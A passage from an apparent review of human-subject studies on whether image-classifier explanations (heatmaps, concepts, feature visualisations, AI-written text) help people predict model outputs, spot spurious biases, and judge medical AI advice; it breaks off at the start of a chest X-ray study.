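If people see an explanation while predicting a model's output, the explanation may give away the answer. A method that tinted every picture red for one class and blue for the other would let people predict perfectly without learning how the classifier works. To prevent this, researchers can show explanations while people study examples and hide them during the test.

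In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a VGG-16 network would detect a cat or a horse in a new picture. Participants saw 12 similar pictures with the network's results, and half also saw LRP heatmaps for these examples.

People predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time with heatmaps and 55.1% without, a difference that was only just significant. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of correct detections, but only 46.9% of false detections and 36.7% of missed animals. They expected the network to be right for 67.3% of the pictures, but it was right for only 42.9%.

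Colin and colleagues developed the approach into a standard test for comparing explanation methods. It works as follows:

1. Participants practise reading explanations and take a quiz on the instructions.
2. They study five pictures with the model's labels. Those in the explanation groups also see a heatmap for each picture.
3. They predict the model's labels for seven new pictures without heatmaps. They can still look back at the five examples, so the test depends less on memory.
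4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 twice with new pictures.

Participants never see the true labels. Each test includes one of the pictures they have just studied, to check that they are paying attention. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed the checks. Each person took part in one of three scenarios and one of eight conditions: six heatmap methods, no explanation, or the control map of eye-catching regions.

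The score compares people who studied $K$ pictures with explanations to people who studied the same pictures without them:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x))}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's label for a new picture, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of people trained with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of people trained without them. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

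In the scenario with huskies and wolves, people trained with Grad-CAM scored 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% in the three tests, while people trained without explanations scored 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The overall score, called Utility, is therefore

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{77.6}{55.7} + \frac{85.7}{66.2} + \frac{84.1}{62.9}\right) \approx \frac{1.39 + 1.29 + 1.34}{3} \approx 1.34$$

Colin and colleagues define Utility as the area under the curve of the Utility-$K$ scores, but this plain average gives the published figure.

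Utility is a poor way to compare different scenarios because it is a ratio. People trained without explanations already predicted about 75% of the labels for leaves, so even perfect predictions would have given a Utility of only 1.33, just below Grad-CAM's score for huskies and wolves.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues chose the scenarios to represent three uses of explanations. The first, modeled on an earlier study of bias detection, used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The third used kit fox and red fox, a pair of ImageNet classes that ResNet-50 often confuses. The model misclassified half of the animal pictures, so anyone who just named the animal would score 50%.

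The table gives the Utility scores. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, while Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.

| Explanation during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
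| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with huskies and wolves. The gradient map, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The control map scored close to 1 throughout, so the gains from heatmaps didn't come just from people studying the pictures more carefully.

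The best method probably depends on the size of the features the network uses. Grad-CAM and Occlusion highlight large areas, which suits a background of snow but not the veins or edge of a leaf. The gradient map can pick out these fine details, but it shows a large area of snow as scattered specks.

For leaves, the advantage also shrank with practice. People trained with gradient maps led by 13 percentage points in the first test but only 4 in the third. The heatmaps may have helped them learn the rule sooner, and others then worked it out from the examples.

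The fox result is harder to interpret. People trained without explanations scored only about 60%, so 15 examples taught them little about the network. The rule for huskies and wolves fits in one sentence, but the network may not follow such a simple rule for the foxes, in which case no explanation could have taught people to predict its answers in a few minutes. The experiment used only one pair of classes, so it can't show that heatmaps are useless for understanding mistakes in general.

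### Does a more faithful heatmap help more?

Colin and colleagues tested three possible reasons why heatmaps sometimes fail, starting with faithfulness, which they measured with the deletion test. More faithful methods were not more useful, and some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. Two other measures of faithfulness predicted Utility no better.

This is a reason not to choose a method by its faithfulness score alone, but it is weak evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter. The comparison involved only six methods, whose maps also differed in coarseness and readability. A faithful but speckled map could help people less than a less faithful one that is easier to read.

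Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by varying the accuracy of the explanations while keeping their format the same. They showed 200 people line graphs of measurements over time, with highlights marking the part that a simulated AI had supposedly used. Each group saw highlights that overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted the AI's classification of 20 graphs with feedback and then 20 without, and could see the highlights throughout.

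Predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. Accuracy did not drop further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Large errors in an explanation can therefore make users' predictions worse, but small differences in faithfulness scores may have no effect. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well. Some of those who did described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so accurate predictions don't prove that someone has understood the rule.

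Because the inputs were graphs, participants could not rely on recognising an object. The thresholds may therefore not apply to photographs, where prior knowledge can compensate for a poor explanation or override a good one.

The second possible reason was complexity. Colin and colleagues measured how much JPEG compression shrank each heatmap, since simpler images shrink more. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but the results for leaves were inconclusive. The maps for foxes were no more complex than the others, so complexity does not explain why they failed.

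### Where the model looks, but not what it sees

Colin and colleagues' third possible reason was that heatmaps in general can show that a network relied on an animal's ears, but not whether the ears' pointed shape, width or colour mattered. Location may be enough to tell whether a network relied on snow or fur, but not to tell apart two kinds of fox when the ears matter for both. Alqaraawi and colleagues make a related point about properties such as contrast and lighting, which a heatmap can't highlight because they belong to the whole picture. In their experiment, 84% of the features that people mentioned after seeing heatmaps were parts of the animal or things next to it, compared with 55% without heatmaps, so the maps may have drawn attention away from other features.

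To test this, Colin and colleagues cut out the most highlighted regions for each class and measured how similar they looked using LPIPS, which approximates human judgements. Similarity scores were between 0.38 and 0.41 for the foxes, compared with 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves. Across all methods and scenarios, higher similarity correlated with lower Utility. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful above some level of similarity.

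Their figures don't fit a simple threshold. Integrated Gradients had a similarity score of 0.411 for leaves, as high as any method's score for the foxes, yet it significantly improved people's predictions for leaves. The correlation also depends heavily on differences between three scenarios that varied in many other ways. The argument is plausible, but a better test is to tell people what the network detected and see whether their predictions improve.

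### Adding concepts

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, ran this test with explanations based on visual concepts. CRAFT finds the concepts as follows:

1. Collect pictures to which the model gives the same label, and cut them into smaller crops.
2. Record the network's internal activations for the crops in a table $A$, and approximate it as $A \approx UW^\top$, using no negative numbers. Each column of $W$ is a concept, and $U$ records how strongly each crop contains it.
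3. Weaken the concepts by random amounts and measure how much the model's output varies. Concepts that cause more variation are more important.
4. Show people the crops that contain each concept most strongly, and a heatmap of where the concept appears in a given picture.

In one example, ResNet-50 labelled an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap marks the area that was important to the prediction but doesn't explain the mistake. CRAFT found two concepts, dirt and ski trousers, which often appear in photographs of people shovelling snow.

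Fel and colleagues used the same three scenarios and compared their results with the earlier scores. The table shows Utility.

| Explanation during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT worked very well for huskies and wolves, where people correctly predicted up to 97.3% of the network's labels. It helped only slightly with leaves. For foxes, people using CRAFT were right between 49% and 57% of the time, which was close to chance and worse than with no explanation.

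This counts against the simplest version of the "where but not what" argument. Concepts helped most where location was already enough, and failed in the scenario that prompted the argument. CRAFT may have missed the features that separate the foxes, or the network may have had no rule simple enough to teach. All four researchers who designed the Utility test also co-wrote *CRAFT*, so a replication by another team would be valuable.

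People can recognise a concept without being able to predict what a model will do with it. Fel and colleagues asked participants to find the odd one out among five crops, four of which showed the same concept. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and lay people 61%, compared with 20% by chance. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and described the concepts they recognised. These tasks test whether concepts make sense to people, but participants didn't have to predict the model's label.

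### Pictures made to excite the network

Feature visualisation is another way to show what a network responds to. It starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the activation of one unit. The resulting image may resemble, for example, a dog's eye or fur.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether feature visualisations help people predict a unit's behaviour. Their 323 online participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. They were about 67% accurate with feature visualisations and 60% with no reference images. But ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit helped just as much.

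These were mostly units deep inside the network, and knowing what one detects doesn't reveal the final label. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) used the same task with 174 people, but with the units for whole classes, which is closer to predicting a label. Its method, MACO, makes more natural-looking images by giving them the same mix of coarse and fine detail as real photographs. People predicted better with MACO than with the older kind of visualisation, which was not significantly better than no visualisation.

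Participants also found a vision transformer harder to predict than two older convolutional networks, so a better classifier isn't necessarily easier for people to predict. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared many networks in a similar way and found that single units did not become easier to understand with larger models, larger datasets or different designs.

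### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers make forward simulation cheaper by replacing the participants with language models. *ConSim* (2025) does this for concept explanations of text classifiers. It describes itself as the first known work to apply forward simulation to concepts, although Fel and colleagues had already done so with people and images.

Language models, like human participants, can rely on prior knowledge when predicting a classifier's answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that explanations made only a limited difference to language models' predictions when the class names were visible. It attributes this mainly to the models solving the classification task themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answer. Colin and colleagues guarded against this in people by making the classifier wrong on half of the animal pictures,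 and an automated test needs a similar safeguard.

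## Spotting a biased or broken model

A classifier can give an image the right label for a bad reason, such as labeling an animal a wolf because there is snow behind it. Researchers call a clue spurious when it appears with the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. Checking labels one at a time may not expose the problem, because most of them are correct. A good explanation might expose it, and the person would then have to decide whether to use the model.

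### Huskies and wolves

The best-known evidence that explanations help people spot a biased or broken model comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced an explanation method called LIME. LIME divides a picture into regions, hides different combinations of them and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a simple formula to the results to give each region a weight, and shows the regions that matter most.

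Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier on purpose. They trained it on 20 photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 new photographs it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then tested 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course:

1. The students saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels. Eight labels were right. The mistakes were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky in snow, labelled "wolf".
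2. They said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart.
3. They saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again.

Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow or the background.

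The change is large, but the explanations may not have caused all of it. No group answered twice without explanations, and some students may have noticed the snow on a second look or taken the repeated questions as a hint that something was wrong. The study also didn't test a sound classifier, so it can't show whether LIME would have lowered trust in a good model too. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. But a later controlled study by Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped people predict a husky-wolf network's labels, so the basic result probably holds for this kind of bias.

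### Working out which clue a network uses

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) tested people on two clues a network might use to classify a picture, the object itself and a caption written on the picture. The researchers trained networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. For one network the caption always named the object, and for another it was always a random word. A network could learn to use the object, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers tested each network on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do much worse.

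Fifty online workers saw four pictures at a time with heatmaps from SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, then rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, both networks relied more on the picture than the caption. But workers rated the caption as more important than the picture for the network trained with accurate captions, and saw no clear difference for the other network.

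A caption is easy to see and name, but that alone doesn't guarantee success. The workers had to judge which of two visible clues mattered more, and the heatmaps did not make that clear. Pixel-level maps often highlight edges, and letters consist largely of edges, so the maps may have made the captions look more important than they were.

The same paper introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which lets a user ask about a clue directly. The user supplies example pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates them from random pictures. For each picture $x$ of class $k$, it calculates $S(x)$, the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move in that direction. The result is the share of the class's pictures for which the score rises:

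$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of pictures in the class. If moving towards "stripes" raises the "zebra" score for 90 out of 100 zebras, the result is 0.9. TCAV's results closely matched how the caption networks behaved, but in this experiment Kim and colleagues tested only the heatmaps with people.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, 2022) made the search harder by using several clues at once. They generated pictures of two abstract animals made of blocks. "Peeky" had one pair of legs moved inwards, while "Stretchy" had that pair moved outwards. When the leg position was ambiguous, Peekies were more likely to be blue and Stretchies red, so colour could help a network tell them apart. The shape of the blocks was also correlated with the type of animal, but the background and posture were not.

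Sixt and colleagues controlled every property of the pictures, so they could change one at a time and measure the effect. Changing the leg position reversed the network's label for 41.7% of pictures, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for the background. Background changes did not consistently raise or lower the network's score.

Participants said whether each property was relevant to the network. One group saw only a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how strongly the network favoured each animal. The second saw counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture altered step by step to change the network's score. The third saw automatically discovered concepts, each with five example pictures and highlighted regions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the 192 people in the analysis.

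| Shown to participants | Overall | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid, which offers no explanation and takes almost no effort to make. Counterfactuals did help people find the colour bias, but they also changed the background slightly, and some participants took this as a sign that the background mattered. People shown concepts did worse than chance. The highlights often covered the whole animal, so they couldn't show whether its colour, shape or legs had affected the model's prediction.

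Many participants also expected a relevant clue to fit every picture. They dismissed colour because they could see blue animals of both kinds, and most who reasoned this way missed the bias. The snow in the husky study would have met this expectation, since it matched the classifier's label in all ten photographs.

### Deciding whether to use the model

People may notice a bias without rejecting the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's labels and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

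Some models were sound. Others had learned from misleading backgrounds or wrongly labelled pictures, had some learned weights replaced with random numbers, or had to label breeds missing from their training data. The sound model received median ratings of 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients, while the model trained on wrong labels received 1, 2 and 1. Participants also rejected the models with random weights or unfamiliar breeds. For all three of these faults, they said they had relied mainly on the models' labels rather than the heatmaps.

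The model with misleading backgrounds received medians of 2, 2 and 3, and some participants still recommended it. With each kind of heatmap, most participants said the heatmap did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but they were unsure whether this was a reason to reject the model.

Everyone in the study saw heatmaps, so the evidence that people relied on labels comes from the reasons they gave. Adebayo and colleagues add that people might behave differently in a task where they had no prior knowledge for judging the labels. But Sixt and colleagues saw a similar gap in their pilot studies, where participants approved models for use even when they knew these were biased. A favourable rating is therefore poor evidence that someone has missed a bias.

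Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested whether faulty explanations would put people off a good model. In a randomised trial, 1,058 online participants guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. Those who saw a heatmap always saw it with the good network's estimate, but the map itself could come from one of three sources:

- the network that had made the estimate
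- a second network, trained on pictures in which the brightness of the background varied with the person's age
- a program that placed random highlights near the edge of the picture

The table shows the average error in years.

| Help given | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Network's estimate | 8.4 |
| Estimate and its own heatmap | 8.0 |
| Estimate and the biased network's heatmap | 8.5 |
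| Estimate and random highlights | 8.7 |

The network's estimate helped, but none of the heatmaps significantly changed accuracy or trust. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the network's estimate. The trial was large enough to have a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference between groups. When the network was introduced as an imperfect teammate called Pat, with no heatmap, the average error was also 8.0.

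Participants rated the real heatmaps 5.37 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, and the random ones 4.71, although the random highlights were not on the face. Some participants noticed, including one who wrote that the AI was bad at recognising faces but followed its age estimates because they seemed mostly correct.

That was sensible, because the estimates came from a good network whatever the heatmap showed. The trial therefore shows that a strange heatmap does little to reduce trust when the predictions look plausible. It did not test whether people would keep trusting a biased network once its predictions became noticeably worse.

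*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether clearer heatmaps help people spot a faulty model. It used "oracle" maps, designed to make the answer obvious through simple, repeated highlighting patterns. People with machine-learning experience compared two networks for detecting trains and buses, one trained on correct labels and the other on pictures of cars, vans and trucks wrongly labelled as trains or buses.

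Participants studied 32 examples, then answered 15 questions about which network to use or which network would be right about a picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Heatmap | Seen only while studying | Seen throughout |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0 | 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| Oracle | 72.2 | 75.6 |

People without heatmaps scored 67.8%, and no other condition differed significantly from this after correction for multiple comparisons. But the published percentages suggest that each condition had only about six people, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement.

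Oracle maps did seem to help people describe the fault. When asked how the two networks differed, 41.7% of people with oracle maps mentioned that one responded to cars and similar vehicles, compared with 16.7% of people without heatmaps and 12.5% of those with ordinary ones. Im and colleagues suggest that some people knew about this behaviour but did not consider it an important difference. Participants interpreted the oracle maps in very different ways, even though the maps followed simple rules.

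### Biases that nobody has warned about

In real use, people may not know what bias to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much this matters. They added one of three clues to the training pictures of a single class: a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned to use the clue, they calculated a spurious score:

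$$\text{SC} = P\big(f(\tilde{x}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is a picture without the clue, $\tilde{x}$ is the same picture with the clue added, $f$ gives the model's label, and $j$ is the class that goes with the clue. If adding a tag changes the label to $j$ for 90 of 100 pictures that had other labels, the score is 0.9. A model counted as biased if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every class and clue.

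Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated dog-breed classifiers for deployment on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious clues. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, the training pictures that most influenced the prediction, or only the model's labels. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Biased model, no warning | Biased model, warning |
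|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Labels only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the biased model. The explanations lowered its median rating only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Influential training pictures also lowered the sound model's rating to 3, so the pictures may have made people more cautious in general. With a warning, only people using TCAV rejected the biased model, and TCAV can test for a clue only if someone has already thought of it.

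More fundamentally, heatmaps can highlight a clue only in pictures that contain it. If none of the inspected X-rays has a hospital tag, the heatmaps can't show that the network relies on such tags. Heatmaps can also raise false alarms. On dog pictures containing a tag, heatmaps from a sound model that ignored the tag still resembled an ideal map of it, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.81 (Adebayo and colleagues count scores above 0.75 as high). Background blur was even harder to detect, and the heatmaps did not reliably reveal it even when the researchers knew it was there.

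*Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious clues. It also proposes a way to compare kinds of explanation on this task. But even if explanations of a biased model differ measurably from those of a sound one, people may not notice the difference or know what it means.

### Why the early success and later failures can both be right

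Snow was an unusually easy clue to find because it was visible, people could name it in one word, and it determined the label in every photograph the students saw. It was also separate from the animal, so highlighting it was enough to explain it. A blur, by contrast, is hard to recognise as a clue even when an explanation highlights the right area.

The students also knew about spurious correlations, and Ribeiro and colleagues asked them directly how the classifier worked. Many of the later studies asked for an overall recommendation instead, so participants had to judge how serious a bias was as well as notice it. In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, the misleading backgrounds were about as visible as the snow in Ribeiro and colleagues' images, and most participants noticed that the heatmaps looked wrong, but they didn't clearly reject the model.

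Explanations can also work well when people know which clue to check. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) asked online workers whether a thick black border had affected a network's prediction. They used one network that had learned to rely on the border and one that had not, and tested each explanation on 25 people. The paper's method, CRP, shows a separate heatmap and example pictures for each concept. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

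| Explanation | Border affected the prediction | Border did not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 |

The question named the border, which was easy to see, yet people using Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing and were the most confident group. Even with CRP, people wrongly blamed the border about 27% of the time. A visible, named clue therefore makes success possible, but the explanation still has to show whether the network uses it.

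Outside an experiment, people also have to find pictures that reveal the bias. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, criticise studies that show participants only examples containing the fault. They trained a text classifier to treat the word "movie" as a sign of a positive review, but fewer than 3.3% of reviews contained the word. Someone checking ten random reviews would have less than a 29% chance of seeing the word. By contrast, all ten photographs in the husky study fitted the snow rule.

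In interviews for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a practitioner pointed out that a few bad heatmaps can't show whether a problem is a real pattern or just noise. Telling them apart requires many pictures, or an experiment that adds and removes the suspected clue.

### Letting software find clues for people to judge

Several newer approaches collect possible clues automatically, so people only have to judge whether a model should be using them. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), crowd workers helped find spurious features by comparing a visualisation of one neuron with a description of the object class. Other workers checked whether the neuron's heatmaps highlighted the same attribute in different pictures. This helps with the problem of isolated examples, because workers see what a feature has in common across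 several images.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, let experts remove unwanted clues from a model. A concept bottleneck model scores a picture for a set of concepts and uses only those scores to choose a label. An expert looking through the concepts in a bird classifier might remove "beach", for example. This may not be enough, because other concepts can carry the same information. The method, called CBDebug, therefore goes further:

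1. It estimates how strongly each training picture contains the removed concepts.
2. It gives more weight to pictures that break the misleading pattern, such as a waterbird on grass.
3. It adds other backgrounds to some of the pictures that follow the pattern.
4. It retrains the model on the new set.

CBDebug improved accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures by up to 26% over the original model. This figure measures the repaired model's performance, not how many biases people can recognise. Experts can't remove a clue that isn't among the concepts they see. The method also treats each concept as acceptable or unacceptable for the whole task, even if the concept is misleading for only one class.

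AI can also search for biases in place of people. The system in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) suggests possible biases in a classifier, writes code to test them on different images, and revises its suggestions based on the results. This may help find biases that nobody suspects, since the agent can test many possibilities and people do not have to infer biases from heatmaps.

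People still have to understand and act on what such a system finds. *DEXTER* (2025) writes reports on a classifier's behaviour, and in its user study 100 crowd workers rated how well the reports reflected the presence or absence of bias. These ratings can show whether a report communicates a bias clearly, but a better test would measure whether readers then reject the biased model and keep the sound one.

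## Doctors and lay people checking medical AI

Most participants in the studies so far were lay people judging animals or everyday objects. Medical studies use tasks that matter outside the experiment, and many recruit doctors, who should be better able to notice when a model is wrong. The tasks are still simplified, since participants usually work online from a single image and can't examine the patient.

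### Four kinds of help with skin photographs

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared lay people with primary care physicians. The 623 lay people first studied the usual warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, such as an irregular border. They then each looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each mole was a melanoma or a harmless nevus. The 153 physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of their 12 photographs, with a list of 445 skin diseases to help them complete the names.

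Everyone saw a classifier's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing more, and the others also saw one kind of explanation:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- three similar photographs with the predicted diagnosis
- a short text by GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI

The classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V was given the resulting label, right or wrong, and asked to justify it from the photograph. GPT-4V therefore wrote its explanation without any information about how the classifier had reached the label.

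Xu and colleagues chose the photographs so that the AI was right about 10 of the 12 for every lay person, and about 9.5 of the 12 on average for physicians. Participants gave two answers for each photograph. Some answered alone and then with the AI, while others answered with the AI's advice first and then reconsidered with it hidden.

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The detailed figures here come from the December 2025 preprint, whose main results agree with two university accounts of the published article. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, reports the same gain and loss for lay people who read the text. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, also reports that physicians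 did best with the prediction alone and gained least from the text.

### Gains and losses by user group

The table shows the change in accuracy with the AI's help, in percentage points. Physicians' accuracy is based only on the first diagnosis they listed. Their gains from right advice are approximate because they come from a regression that estimates the gap between right and wrong advice.

| Shown to participants | Lay people: AI right | Lay people: AI wrong | Lay people: all | Physicians: AI right | Physicians: AI wrong | Physicians: all |
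|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | about +35 | about 0 | +25.8 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | about +27 | about 0 | +21.6 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | about +26 | about 0 | +21.0 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | about +22 | about 0 | +17.7 |

Lay people's overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The text helped them most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, so its lead in the "all" column depends on how often the AI was right. If $p$ is that share, $g$ the gain from right advice and $l$ the loss from wrong advice, the overall change is

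$$\Delta = p\,g - (1-p)\,l$$

The AI was right on 10 of the 12 photographs, so for the text this gives $0.833 \times 13.4 - 0.167 \times 21.1 \approx 7.7$. If the AI were right half the time and people reacted to it in the same way, the text would lower accuracy by about 3.9 points and the prediction alone would lower it by 3.0. Accuracy is higher with the text than with the prediction alone only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

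The evidence that text makes people more deferential is moderate. Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss from text, relative to the prediction alone, was statistically significant, but the difference between them was.

The average also combines uneven gains. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, and the smaller gain was not significant. The AI therefore did almost nothing to reduce missed melanomas, which are more dangerous than false alarms.

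Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people still gained about 9 points more from the text than from similar photographs, and about 11 more than from Grad-CAM. They apparently found the text convincing regardless of its quality.

The texts rarely described signs that weren't there. In one case, the classifier labelled an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and the text described the mole's two halves as not matching. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but a harmless mole can be asymmetrical too. The visual-fidelity score from He and colleagues would not catch this kind of error, since the details are real, but their contrastiveness score might.

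GPT-4V is now an old model, and it was instructed to list only criteria it was certain of. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have made it sound confident. A different explanation format might have a different effect. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), who study explanation formats in physicians, describe their impact on medical decisions as unclear.

### Did the physicians resist the errors?

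Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians were resilient because wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. But without help, only 11.5% of their first diagnoses were right. Unless they did much better on the photographs that the AI got wrong, their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another would appear as resilient as one who spotted the AI's mistake.

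The answer format may also have protected physicians from the AI's wrong suggestions. With the AI's help, the share of cases with the right diagnosis among the three rose by 43.5 percentage points, about twice the gain for the first diagnosis. Physicians often seem to have added the AI's suggestion below their own first choice, so a wrong suggestion did not affect that choice.

Comparing the physicians with 320 medical students is more informative because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they were wrong on every case the AI got wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less.

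This fits the idea that expertise protects people, but the measure mixes deference with lack of skill. Someone who ignored the AI but couldn't diagnose those cases would count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8% compared with 72.5%). Each of the 12 photographs counts for 8.3 percentage points, so correctly diagnosing one of the two that the AI got wrong could account for much of that gap.

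Columbia DBMI goes further and says resilience scales directly with clinical experience, but the preprint's estimates for years of practice don't show a steady trend.

The text did make physicians' confidence track their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without any AI. A doctor who knows when a diagnosis may be wrong can ask for a second opinion, even if the explanation hasn't made the diagnosis more accurate.

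### Right and wrong explanations on chest X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, gave 85 doctors and medical students a task they could do reasonably well unaided. The participants had learned to read chest X-rays, but most were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether the finding was absent, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

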